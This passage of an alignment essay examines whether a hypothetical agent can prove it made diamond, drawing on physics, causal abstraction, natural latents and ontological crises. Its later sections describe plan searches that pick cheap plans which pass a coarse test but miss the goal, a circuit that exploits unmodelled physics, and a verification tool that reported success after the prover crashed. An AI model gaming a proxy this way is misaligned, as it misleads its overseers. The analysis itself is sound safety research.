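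The kinetic limit was the obstacle for decades. The Boltzmann equation treats two spheres that are about to collide as independent, but collisions create correlations between spheres. Lanford proved in 1975 that the equation holds anyway, though only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions, which in ordinary air is less than a billionth of a second. *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2024) extends the result, for spheres in unbounded space, to as long as the Boltzmann equation has a smooth solution.

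Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics*, explain how Deng, Hani and Ma extend Lanford's result to longer times. Lanford added up the contributions of all possible collision histories, but that sum diverges over longer times. Deng, Hani and Ma divide time into short layers. In each layer, they compare the part of the gas where spheres are still independent directly with the Boltzmann equation, and trace histories further back only for the correlated spheres. Those histories contain loops, where spheres meet again after a chain of earlier collisions. Each additional loop multiplies the number of possible histories by a power of |log ε|. But a loop requires very precise aim, which reduces the history's probability by a power of ε, and for small ε this reduction outweighs the growth in the number of histories.

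### A theorem for no real container

The result is a guarantee about almost every microstate. For any fixed time, the averages of density, velocity and temperature over the real spheres converge in probability to the values that the fluid equations give, so the chance of any noticeable disagreement shrinks to zero in the limit. Behind this is a bound on the error in the kinetic limit. For groups of up to |log ε| spheres, the total difference between their true joint distribution and the one that the Boltzmann equation predicts for independent spheres is at most

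ε^θ

where θ is a positive constant that depends only on the number of dimensions. The bound could still be weak for real atoms. If θ were 0.01, for example, it would be 0.79 for ε = 10⁻¹⁰. That allows about 40% of the probability to be in the wrong place, since the total counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is in excess.

The theorem also requires that

max(1, α) × max(1, *A*) × max(1, *T*) ≪ (log|log ε|)^(1/2)

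where *T* is the length of time and *A* limits the size of the solution and how steeply it varies at the start. The sign ≪ means "smaller by a sufficiently large constant factor", and the theorem doesn't give the factor. A larger α therefore leaves less room for *T*, and the right-hand side grows extraordinarily slowly as ε shrinks. An atom is roughly 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, so for a box one metre wide ε is about 10⁻¹⁰, and

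|log ε| ≈ 23.0, log 23.0 ≈ 3.14, √3.14 ≈ 1.8.

The left-hand side is never below 1, so the condition is hard to satisfy even before including the unknown factor. For air in the same box, α alone is about 3 million, and even an α of 10 would require spheres smaller than 1 divided by a number with 10⁴³ digits. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about any real container, so an agent can't use it to bound the error for its own box. It does show that the fluid equations follow from the collisions in an ideal limit, which is what Hilbert asked for.

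The theorem also assumes a smooth solution of the fluid equations, which is a restriction because such a solution may not last. OpenAI (2026) announced in September that its models had proved, with a version in Lean, that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can develop a singularity in finite time. The example is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches.

Real atoms aren't hard spheres either, but Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, extended the long-time kinetic limit to particles that repel one another smoothly at short range. They also describe an OpenAI proof from October 2026 that allows some attraction between particles. That proof gives no rate of convergence, so an agent can't use it to work out how large the error is for any particular number of atoms.

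### Does the derivation cover real fluids?

Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, accepts the mathematics of the fluid derivation but argues that it has two physical flaws. First, the spheres fill almost none of the box. Their share of the volume is proportional to *N*ε³ = αε, which goes to zero in the kinetic limit, so Gao concludes that the result describes a "rescaled gas" and not a true fluid. Second, independence fails in a dense fluid because the same particles keep colliding. Gao argues that the Boltzmann equation therefore can't serve as a step towards the fluid equations.

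The point about volume correctly describes what the theorem covers. *Some Considerations on the Fluid-Dynamical Limit of Particle Systems* (Pulvirenti and Simonella, 2026) explains that deriving fluid equations through the Boltzmann equation always gives the pressure of a perfect gas, which is density times temperature in suitable units, whereas the pressure of a dense fluid depends on the forces between its particles. A direct derivation for dense fluids would keep *N*ε³ fixed instead. It would have to show that each small region settles into equilibrium, and nobody has proved this for particles that obey Newton's laws alone. The full result exists only for systems with added random noise.

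A dilute gas is still a fluid. The molecules in ordinary air fill less than a thousandth of its volume, yet air has winds, sound waves and turbulence. Gao's requirement that a true fluid be dense would exclude air.

Gao's argument about independence is weaker. Deng, Hani and Ma assume near-independence only at the start and prove that enough of it survives. Their restriction on α also keeps the gas very dilute throughout, so the dense cases where Gao shows that independence fails never arise. Gao has found a limit on the theorem's scope rather than a gap in the reasoning. Deng, Hani and Ma state that limit fairly clearly by tying their claim to Boltzmann's kinetic theory.

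That limit keeps the theorem from applying to the diamond agent's work. In a solid, every atom interacts with its neighbours all the time. The closest match in diamond-making is the thin gas in chemical vapour deposition, but its molecules react with one another and with the surface, which hard spheres can't do.

### Proving that atoms form crystals

A proof about solid carbon would ideally start one step earlier, by deriving the crystal itself from the forces between atoms. This is surprisingly difficult. Blanc and Lewin (2015), in *The crystallization conjecture*, review attempts to do it in the simplest setting, at a temperature of absolute zero. Give each pair of particles an energy *V* that depends only on the distance between them, and find the arrangement of *N* particles that minimizes the total:

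energy = sum of *V*(distance between *i* and *j*) over all pairs

The conjecture is that for realistic choices of *V*, this arrangement becomes periodic as *N* grows.

In one dimension, mathematicians have proved that crystals form for some standard choices of *V*. In two dimensions, the cleanest result is for "sticky discs", which can't overlap and which attract each other only when they touch. Their lowest-energy arrangement is a hexagonal lattice, which packs them most tightly. Later proofs allow smoother forces, but only under restrictive conditions. Blanc and Lewin described the three-dimensional problem as completely open, although one proof had succeeded by adding a term that favours particular angles between bonds. They knew of no broad class of forces for which anyone could prove that crystals form.

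They also warn in their review that, in one dimension, an arbitrarily small but rapidly oscillating change to *V* can turn a periodic arrangement into one that never repeats. Nobody knows the exact *V* for real atoms, so a theorem about an approximate *V* might not apply to them.

Diamond is difficult for these methods because most of the proofs in two and three dimensions rely on tight packing, and diamond has an open structure. Touching spheres in a diamond arrangement fill only 34% of space, compared with 74% for the tightest packing, and each has four neighbours instead of twelve. A model of carbon therefore needs forces that depend on angles. Recent papers include such forces, but in idealized forms. *Crystallization in the Winterbottom shape and sharp fluctuation laws*, a 2025 paper on crystals growing on a surface, uses a two-dimensional model with an angle term that has a sharp corner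 at 180 degrees. The examples in *Emergence of rigid Polycrystals from atomistic Systems with general Interactions* (2026) combine sticky discs with a large fixed penalty for every wrong angle.

Even a complete solution for carbon would probably not give the agent the structure of diamond. At zero pressure, graphite has the lowest energy by a small margin, so the theorem would again give the wrong phase. The agent does better to take diamond's structure from X-ray measurements and put it in the trusted model.

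### Microstates that run backwards

In an isolated box, no correct proof can eliminate the exceptions and cover the whole block. Suppose that graphite in such a box turns into diamond, and we then reverse the velocity of every atom. Newton's laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the atoms retrace their paths and the diamond turns back into graphite. Reversing the velocities doesn't change the density, temperature or pressure, so the reversed microstate belongs to the same block as the original. That block therefore contains at least one microstate that won't stay diamond.

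In 1876 the physicist Josef Loschmidt used reversal as an objection to Boltzmann. Under the Boltzmann equation, entropy increases until the gas reaches equilibrium, even though the collisions follow the same laws forwards and backwards in time. If we let a gas spread out and then reverse its velocities, the equation predicts that it will stay spread out, while the real spheres gather together again. Lanford's theorem showed that there is no contradiction, because it assumes that the spheres start almost independent. The reversed spheres aren't, since their velocities depend precisely on the collisions they have just been through.

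Such microstates are extremely rare. The motion of an isolated system preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta, and so does reversing velocities. The reversed microstates that lead back to a given starting set therefore occupy as much volume as that set. If *N* molecules start in the left half of a box and spread through all of it, the microstates that would take them back make up roughly 1 in 2^*N* of those available. If *N* is the number of carbon atoms in the box, 2^*N* has 5 × 10²² digits. A random disturbance will practically never produce one of these microstates, but if a plan deliberately prepared them, the premise about μ would fail.

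Recurrence limits how long a guarantee can last. Henri Poincaré proved that if an isolated system has only a finite volume of microstates available, almost every microstate eventually returns as close as we like to where it started. Some microstates in a small region may leave and never come back. After one step they occupy a new set of the same volume, after two steps another, and so on. No two of these sets can overlap, because tracing the overlap back in time would show that some of the microstates had returned. Infinitely many separate sets of equal volume fit into a finite volume only if each set has zero volume.

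So if the molecules start in the left half, almost every starting microstate will bring them all back there at some time. The average wait is the reciprocal of the probability of finding them all there. In the Ehrenfest model, that is about a trillion steps for 40 molecules. For *N* = 1.76 × 10²³ molecules, it is 2^*N* steps, which is so long that it makes no difference whether a step takes a nanosecond or a year. Still, a proof that almost every microstate keeps the gas spread out forever would be wrong, so the agent has to name a time limit, as the metastable bound does by counting *n* steps.

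## Choosing the coarse variables and keeping the goal attached to them

So far we have given the agent its coarse variables, such as density and temperature. In practice someone has to choose them or the agent has to learn them, and most methods select variables that predict well. But variables can predict everything the agent will ever observe and still leave out whether the carbon is diamond.

### World models reduced to what an agent can observe

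In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) ask how small a simulated world can be while an AI system inside it still can't tell it from the full version. They want to reduce the computation needed to test AI systems before release. A simulation for a simple robot only has to include whatever affects how the robot's actions turn into observations, not the quantum dynamics of the whole planet.

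The *interface* is the set of these probabilities for every sequence of actions. A world model is a set of hidden states with rules that reproduce the interface, and many world models reproduce the same interface. The obvious way to shrink a world model is bisimulation, which merges two states if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for the next observation and the next block of merged states.

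Merging can stop too early. Suppose a lamp flashes the same colour forever, either green or red with equal probability. Two world models reproduce this:

- The world starts in the state "green" or the state "red" at random and stays there.
- The world starts in the state "undecided". At the first flash it picks a colour at random, and from then on it stays in the state "green" or "red".

One model has two states and the other has three, yet bisimulation can't merge any states in either. The third state, "undecided", is redundant because it behaves exactly like an even mixture of "green" and "red", but bisimulation only merges individual states that behave alike. For some interfaces, every world model has some redundancy of this kind. Rosas and colleagues can always remove it by allowing negative "probabilities", but then nobody can simulate the hidden states, because an event can't have a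 probability of −0.1.

The result is simpler for *predictive* models, whose states contain no information about the future beyond what past actions and observations provide. The smallest predictive model is unique. Each of its states groups together all histories that give the same predictions for every sequence of future actions. Rosas and colleagues prove that bisimulation reduces every predictive model to this one. An agent could build it from any correct world model by updating its beliefs about the hidden states with Bayes' rule and merging the beliefs that make the same predictions. For the lamp, the smallest predictive model has three states, because an agent can't know the colour before the first flash. A model that isn't predictive can sometimes be smaller.

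### A vault that hides the diamond

Suppose some carbon is in a sealed vault with two buttons. The left button turns the carbon into diamond, and the right one turns it into graphite. Both light the same lamp, and after that the agent cannot open the vault or change the lamp.

| Button | Contents of the vault | All later observations | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Diamond | Lamp on | True |
| Right | Graphite | Lamp on | False |

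The two worlds look identical forever, so bisimulation merges them. The smallest predictive model also merges them, because "left, then lamp" and "right, then lamp" lead to the same predictions. An agent that kept only this model would forget which button it had pressed. The model has closed dynamics and its predictions about the lamp are never wrong, but no sound coarse predicate can be true in the merged state, so the agent can never prove that it has made diamond.

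This does no harm if the only question is how an AI system will behave, since a system can't respond to a difference it can't detect. But a tester who wants to know whether the system made diamond needs a simulation that tracks the diamond. The definitions in *AI in a vat* allow this, because an outcome can include a reward as well as an observation. If the reward depends on *P*, the two worlds have different outcomes and bisimulation keeps them distinct.

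The same fix works for choosing coarse variables in general. The procedure starts with one block where *P* is true and one where it is false, and splits them only as far as closed dynamics requires. For a real crystal, this could produce an enormous number of blocks, and the agent may be unable to tell which one it is in. In the vault, the agent has to rely on a premise in its trusted model about what each button does.

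### The same density, set in two ways

Another danger is that the agent changes the carbon as well as observing it. In a jeweller's stock, a density of 3.50 grams per cubic centimetre may reliably indicate diamond. But an agent that tries to produce that density could arrange the carbon in a way no jeweller has seen, and the result might not be diamond. *Causal abstraction* is the study of when coarse variables remain correct under such interventions.

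A causal model gives each variable an equation that determines its value from other variables. An *intervention* replaces one or more of these equations with fixed values and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) apply the commuting condition from earlier to interventions. Intervening in the fine model and then translating the result into coarse variables must give the same answer as translating the intervention first and then carrying it out in the coarse model.

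An earlier definition, from Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, let the modeller choose the translation between interventions separately from the map between states. Beckers and Halpern show that two unrelated models could then count as abstractions of each other if the only permitted intervention was to do nothing and each model gave all its probability to a single starting condition. In their own definition, the map between states determines the translation, and the match has to hold for every starting condition.

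One of their examples describes an object by its mass *m*, velocity *v* and height *h*. The coarse variables are its kinetic energy, ½*mv*², and its potential energy, 9.81*mh*. Suppose someone doubles the mass. With the mass fixed at its new value, some velocity and height would still give any energies we like, so the definition translates the intervention as "do nothing". But if the velocity and height stay the same, both energies double. The coarse model is correct only if we forbid interventions on the mass alone, for example by requiring every intervention to set all three variables. An agent could restrict its own actions this way, but its builders would also have to ensure that nothing else in the environment changes the mass.

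Some coarse variables can't be set independently. Beckers and Halpern consider a grid of 10,000 pixels and count the black ones in the upper half and in the left half. The halves overlap, so making the whole upper half black puts at least 2,500 black pixels in the left half. They call an abstraction *strong* if every coarse intervention has a fine counterpart, which rules out this pair of counts. The density, temperature and pressure of a gas in equilibrium also fail, because any two determine the third.

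Beckers and Halpern expect *constructive* abstraction to be the most useful version. It is a kind of strong abstraction that sorts the fine variables into separate groups and computes each coarse variable from one group. In a classical model of a solid, density depends on the atoms' positions and temperature on their momenta, so these two can be kept separate, but pressure depends on both positions and momenta. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from some technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that aren't, so either the technical conditions exclude them or the conjecture is false. Strong abstraction is demanding because, as *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes, the results of all interventions that fix variables are enough to identify an entire causal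 model.

A coarse value is ambiguous if two ways of setting it have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which is the sum of HDL and LDL. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so raising total cholesterol has no definite effect. The *abstract invariance condition* forbids such cases by allowing two fine values to share a coarse value only if they have the same coarse effects.

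Density does not meet this condition. Starting with graphite, an agent could raise the density to 3.50 by turning nearly all of it into diamond, or by adding enough metal to make the earlier block of graphite and metal. If the agent then applies strong acid, the diamond survives, but the metal in the block dissolves and leaves light, porous graphite.

Xia and Bareinboim repair ambiguous variables by treating each coarse value as a probability distribution over the fine values it could stand for. In their running example, two insurance plans are cheap, but claims succeed with probability 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other. One company's cheap customers have the better plan 80% of the time, so their claims succeed with probability

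0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Only 20% of the other company's customers on cheap plans have it, which gives an average of 0.26. These averages help predict what happens to existing customers, but they are risky for an agent that chooses how to set the coarse value, because its choice can change the distribution. If the agent knows only that the plan is cheap, it can guarantee just 0.1.

### Which actions count as which interventions

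An intervention is an operation on a causal model, not a physical action an agent takes, such as opening a valve or turning up a furnace. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that a causal model makes no testable predictions until someone specifies which actions correspond to which interventions.

In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, Sofia believes that *A* causes *B*, so she predicts that setting *B* to 5 will leave *A* unaffected. Omar does something that makes *B* equal 5, but *A* becomes 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on *A* as well. He tries something else, *B* becomes 5 while *A* keeps its usual distribution, and Sofia takes this as confirmation. But she would have rejected any other result as a badly performed experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention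 only when its result matches the model's prediction, every causal model that fits the undisturbed data passes every test. They also prove that several requirements, each attractive on its own, together force the rule to be circular in this way.

The builders of the diamond agent can avoid this by fixing the correspondence before they run experiments. They might specify in the trusted model that opening a certain valve for a minute raises the pressure by a certain amount and changes nothing else. If the carbon then behaves unexpectedly, they know one of their premises is false, and they can't explain the result away by deciding afterwards that the valve did something different.

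### Variables that two models must share

Causal abstraction can test a variable that somebody has proposed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask which variables one agent can be sure of finding in another agent's model. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different *latent* variables, meaning variables that they infer and don't observe directly. Two conditions matter:

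- **Mediation.** A variable *M* is a mediator if *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we know *M*.
- **Redundancy.** A variable *R* is redundant if *X*₁ alone determines it and *X*₂ alone determines it too.

For example, the bias of a coin mediates between two batches of flips, because once we know the bias, one batch provides no further information about the other.

The main theorem is that every mediator determines every redundant variable. To see why, suppose *R* can be calculated from *X*₁ and also from *X*₂. Once we know *M*, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so the results of the two calculations are independent too. But the results are always equal, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies. So once we know *M*, *R* has only one possible value.

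A *natural latent* is both a mediator and redundant. If Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's is a mediator, Bob's variable determines hers. Conversely, if Alice's variable is a mediator and is determined by any mediator Bob might use, it is a natural latent. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂, since each is trivially a mediator, so each alone must determine Alice's variable, which is the redundancy condition. As a commenter on *Natural Latents* points out, the converse has to assume that Alice's variable is a mediator, because otherwise she could choose a constant, which everything determines.

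The theorem tolerates small errors, measured in bits of *entropy*. Zero bits means that one variable determines another, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If *M* is a mediator to within ε_med and each part determines *R* to within ε_red, then

uncertainty about *R* given *M* ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. Carol flips it 1,000 times and records whether heads or tails was more common, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch determines the first result to within 0.058 bits. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 6% of possible coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, because their results are hard to predict. The theorem guarantees that the bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits.

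### Does "is diamond" qualify?

Wentworth and Lorell expect temperature to be approximately a natural latent for a gas in equilibrium, because it can be determined from any sizeable piece of the gas, and distant pieces are almost independent given the temperature. Diamond is less straightforward. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the microstates of the left and right halves of the box, and let *R* be the truth value of *P*.

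If every box is either almost pure diamond or almost pure graphite, we can determine *R* from either half, so *R* is redundant. But it isn't a mediator, because even if we know that the box holds diamond, we can infer from a hot left half that the right half is probably hot too. The halves are also likely to contain similar amounts of nitrogen, because they came from the same furnace. "Is diamond" is therefore only part of a natural latent, which would also have to include the temperature, the nitrogen content and anything else the halves share.

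The main theorem requires *R* to satisfy only the redundancy condition. Any model that fully explains what the halves have in common must contain enough information to determine whether the box holds diamond, even if none of its variables is called "diamond". This is encouraging for anyone who has to find diamond in a model they didn't write, although the theorem doesn't explain how to find it.

The guarantee is also weaker than would be ideal for a proof-based agent. Suppose each half leaves a 1% chance of being wrong about *R*, which is an uncertainty of 0.081 bits. If the other model's variable is a perfect mediator, it determines *R* to within 0.16 bits. *R* could then be a toss-up for 16% of boxes and certain for the rest, so the best guess would be wrong for 8% of boxes.

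Even redundancy fails near the 99% threshold. If 99.2% of the atoms in the left half have four carbon neighbours, the whole box passes only if the figure for the right half is at least 98.8%, and data from the left half may not be enough to determine that. We chose the threshold, so a model of carbon would not necessarily include it. Redundancy fails more completely for the diamond in the sealed vault, because the diamond leaves no trace in anything the agent can observe.

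The result also depends on which two parts of the world we choose. Wentworth and Lorell suggest comparing a system's state now with its state much later. In that case, the natural latent should be whatever the system conserves. A cold diamond conserves its phase, but also every atom's neighbours and the position of every vacancy in the crystal, so the natural latent would be almost as detailed as the microstate.

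All of this assumes that the two agents make exactly the same predictions, and it can fail when their predictions differ slightly. In *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, one agent is almost certain that a channel transmits a million random bits perfectly, and another is almost certain that its output has nothing to do with its input. Each gives a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ to the other being right. By a standard measure their predictions differ by only about 50 bits, but one agent's natural latent contains a million bits and the other's contains none. The post also gives a bound for one way of constructing the latents, but the bound weakens as the number of variables grows.

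Commenters on the post question whether this is a defect, since a small amount of decisive evidence *should* sometimes change people's concepts. That seems right for scientists, but an agent whose goal is stated in the old concepts then has to work out what the goal means in the new ones.

### When the model of the atoms changes

Keeping the old concepts is unsafe. An Arbital article describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms and measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. It then tries to make diamond in the universe outside that computer, and nobody knows what it would do in ours. The article proposed no formula for moving the goal to a better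 theory.

De Blanc's method, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems*, is an attempt at one for small models. Both the old and the new model have finitely many hidden states. For each action, a table *T* gives the probabilities of the next state, and another table *A* gives the probabilities of what the agent observes in each state. The method looks for a map φ from new states to old ones and a map φ⁻¹ back again. Both can give probabilities instead of a single state, and φ⁻¹ need not be a true inverse. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, the maps should make these approximations as close as possible, reading each product from right to left:

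- φ⁻¹*T*₀φ ≈ *T*₁ and φ*T*₁φ⁻¹ ≈ *T*₀ for every action, so that each model can predict the other's next state.
- *A*₀φ ≈ *A*₁ and *A*₁φ⁻¹ ≈ *A*₀, so that the models predict the same observations.

The new utility of a state is then the average old utility of the states that φ assigns to it, written *U*∘φ.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four cells, then discovers that it has five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. A simple search program, run ten times from random starting points, found this as its best map:

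| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

Only new cell 5 corresponds to the old right end, so it gets a utility of 1 and the others get 0, as most people would expect.

The match between the dynamics is much rougher than the match between the goals. Suppose the agent is in the middle cell and moves right. In the old model, it starts in cell 2 or 3 with about equal probability and ends in cell 3 or 4. Translating back with φ⁻¹ gives a probability of about 0.50 for new cell 5, 0.36 for cell 4 and 0.14 for cell 3. The agent is actually certain to be in new cell 4. The goal still translated well because the agent can see when it has reached the end.

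Readers have raised two main objections to the method. One is that the agent may not need to search for φ, because the evidence for a new theory usually shows how it relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with its own rules for combining velocities. This objection is convincing for carbon, since in nuclear physics a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons.

The other problem is that *U*∘φ can be too crude. Suppose an agent wants to be as far to the right as possible on a line with ten positions, and discovers that there are really a hundred. If each old position covers ten new ones, the agent gains nothing by moving from position 90 to 99. A map that gives probabilities can smooth out the steps, but the method doesn't require it to. One proposed remedy is to prefer smooth, simple or symmetrical utility functions, but the builders must then also specify how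 strongly to prefer them. The problem affects a yes-or-no goal such as *P* less than it affects a goal of making as much diamond as possible.

Like the reduced world models, the method also matches dynamics and observations but ignores utility. Suppose someone sealed a vault before the agent arrived, and the only action that affects the contents destroys them, whatever they are. The states "diamond inside" and "graphite inside" then have the same dynamics and produce the same observations, so a map that swaps them gets exactly the same score as the correct one. An agent using the swapped map would protect the graphite and be willing to destroy the diamond.

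### Carrying a proof into the new model

The best case for an agent that acts on proof is a map φ that assigns exactly one old microstate to each new microstate *x*′. The new goal is then *P*′(*x*′) = *P*(φ(*x*′)). The new abstraction map is φ followed by *f*, so the old model of the atoms becomes a middle level between the new physics and the density. If *Q* was sound before, *Q*(*f*(φ(*x*′))) implies *P*(φ(*x*′)), which is *P*′(*x*′), so *Q* is still sound. Proofs that every run reaches the goal also carry over if the old model can match every step of the new one.

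In real physics, carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, which a model with unchangeable atoms can't represent. The 99% threshold leaves room for this, because even carbon from recently living plants contains only about one carbon-14 atom in a trillion. If all of them decayed, about a trillion atoms in the box would fail, and the threshold allows 1.76 × 10²¹.

Half-broken bonds are harder to handle. If φ gives only a probability that two atoms are bonded, *P*′ becomes a probability too, and someone has to choose a minimum value for it, which the old goal doesn't specify. Arbital similarly argues that whether carbon-14 should count as carbon depends on what the builders care about as well as on physics.

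### Is the problem an artefact of the diamond example?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the objection mentioned near the start, that the diamond example tempts people to write a model by hand. In the comments on the Arbital article, he argues that this makes the whole difficulty look like an artefact of the toy problem. He says that more promising proposals define the agent's behaviour in terms of its perceptions, and that whatever process first taught the agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again after a change in physics. He reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom independently had the same reaction. Christiano accepts that getting agents to care about the outside world is a real problem, but he finds this a strange way to describe it.

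The article's partial answer is that an agent unsure what its goal means could ask its programmers. But the agent would then have to find the programmers in its new model, which is the same problem again. If it defines them only by sense data, it may have trouble separating them from the signals on its sensors, and a definition that refers to the world can break when the model changes. According to the article, this problem should arise long before any new physics, because an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamond much sooner than it discovers what lies beneath quarks.

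Christiano's argument is strong for systems that learn their concepts, because they can keep learning when the model changes. It doesn't remove the problem for a proof-based agent, whose verifier needs an exact statement to check. Having the agent prove that a learned classifier will label the box "diamond" wouldn't remove it either, because the label would be another coarse variable, and somebody would still have to show that it implies *P*.

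## How a valid proof can be followed by failure

Suppose the agent has a valid proof that its plan will make diamond, but after it carries out the plan, the box fails *P*. Since the reasoning was correct, at least one premise must have been false. The remedy depends on which one, because fixing an error in the instrument won't correct an omission in the model, and vice versa.

### From the reading to the atoms

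The plan is certain to work if four statements are true:

1. The instruments give the present coarse state, or a range that contains it.
2. The trusted model includes every coarse state that the plan can lead to from there.
3. *Q* is true in all the final states that the model allows.
4. Wherever *Q* is true, every microstate that can really occur satisfies *P*.

The checker verifies the third statement. It verifies the fourth only if the proof includes the argument about atoms, which itself depends on premises such as the absence of metal. Without that argument, the agent is assuming that *Q* is sound. The first two statements are about the box itself, so no reasoning inside a computer can establish them.

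The first can fail because an instrument measures something slightly different from the coarse variable. A common way to find a solid's density is to weigh it in air and then under water:

density = (density of water) × (weight in air) / (weight in air − weight under water)

The two weights give only how many times denser than water the solid is. Water has a density of about 0.997 grams per cubic centimetre at 25 °C. If the agent uses 1.000 instead, a solid with a density of 3.490 appears to have one of 3.500 and passes the test, although it may contain more graphite than the goal allows.

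The second statement fails if the model of the atoms is wrong, for instance if it overestimates the energy barrier between diamond and graphite.

Failure can also come from something that happens between the times the model describes. Suppose the model moves in steps of an hour, and one of its rules is that diamond stays diamond if the furnace is at 1000 K at the start and end of the step. A fault heats the furnace to 3000 K for 45 minutes, and the furnace cools to 1000 K before the next reading. At 3000 K, a surface atom crosses the barrier of 7 electronvolts used earlier after about 0.014 seconds on average. If the crystal changes one layer at a time, 1% of its atoms will be in graphite after about 43 minutes. The box then no longer meets the goal, although both temperature readings are normal.

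The block of graphite and metal makes the fourth statement false, since it has the right density but contains no diamond. If the agent has proved only that *P* is typical, the fourth statement also depends on an assumption about probability, such as that flaws in the crystal occur independently.

### Searching for plans that pass

A coarse test can be reliable for plans chosen at random and very unreliable for plans that an agent finds by searching. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all candidate plans pass the test but miss the goal, and a fraction *q* pass the test and achieve it. If the agent chooses at random among the plans that pass, it fails with probability

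*p* / (*p* + *q*).

Let *p* be 0.001% and *q* be 1%. Out of a million plans, 10,000 pass and succeed while 10 pass and fail, so the agent fails about one time in a thousand.

Now suppose the search is *w* times as likely to pick any particular failing plan as any particular successful one. The probability of failure becomes

*wp* / (*wp* + *q*)

and approaches 1 as *w* grows, although the test and the plans stay the same:

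| *w* | Probability that the chosen plan fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 99% |

The agent doesn't have to want to fail for *w* to be large. Diamond takes high pressure or slow growth to make, and pressing graphite and metal into a block is probably cheaper. Suppose every failing plan is cheaper than every successful one, and the agent takes the cheapest plan that passes out of *n* random candidates. It then fails whenever the candidates include at least one plan that passes and misses the goal, which has probability

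1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

This agent's chance of failure rises with the number of candidates it searches, from about 1% for a thousand candidates to 63% for 100,000 and 99.995% for a million.

An agent that looks for the highest density will also choose metal, because ordinary diamond can't exceed 3.515. Adding an upper limit of 3.515 to the test doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can adjust the proportions of graphite and metal until the mixture's density passes.

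Asking for a proof of *Q* doesn't help either, because each of these failing plans can come with a valid one. Soundness does help. If *Q* is sound and the model is correct, no plan can pass the test and miss the goal. Then *p* is 0, and the probability of failure is 0 however large *w* is. (Bounds that are sound but loose are safe for the same reason, which is why davidad expected them to cause refusals and not disasters.)

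However, the density condition is sound only if the premise *M*, about what the solid contains, is true. If the agent has to prove *M* for every plan, the search can't return a plan that makes *M* false. If the builders just assumed *M* because they had never seen a sample containing metal, the search may well return such a plan.

With a typical condition, the number of candidate plans is not the main danger. Suppose the random arrangement of atoms makes each plan miss the goal with probability at most η. The probability that at least one of *n* plans misses is then at most *n*η. For a diamond with independent flaws, η was at most exp(−8.8 × 10¹⁸), so *n*η is negligible even if *n* includes every plan that fits in a trillion bits.

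But η may not apply to every plan. A plan that contaminates the carbon, or makes flaws appear in huge clumps, violates the assumption behind η, and its real probability of failure could be close to 1. If such plans need few resources, a search that favors low resource use will tend to pick them. A sound condition covers these plans too, because it holds for every microstate in the block, however that microstate was produced.

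A search can also use physics that is missing from the designer's model. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip, scoring each candidate by how the real chip performed. According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the task was to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any external components. The circuit worked after thousands of generations. Some parts that looked unnecessary on the circuit diagram turned out to be essential, including cells with no wiring through which they could affect the output.

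Thompson's search could exploit these effects because it ran on the real chip. A search that runs inside a model can instead find plans that work only because of the model's errors.

### Bugs in verified software

Verified software is good evidence on where proofs fail in practice, because researchers can read all the code and the premises. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems in which several servers cooperate to store data or run a program. All three had machine-checked proofs. Fonseca and colleagues read the code, simulated faults in the network and the file system, and checked whether a bug in one system also appeared in the others. They found 16 bugs:

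| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a client's whole request would arrive at once, and crashed when only part of it did |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked a condition that was already certain to be true, so the test could never fail |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool stopped reading before it reached the message that the prover had crashed, and reported success |

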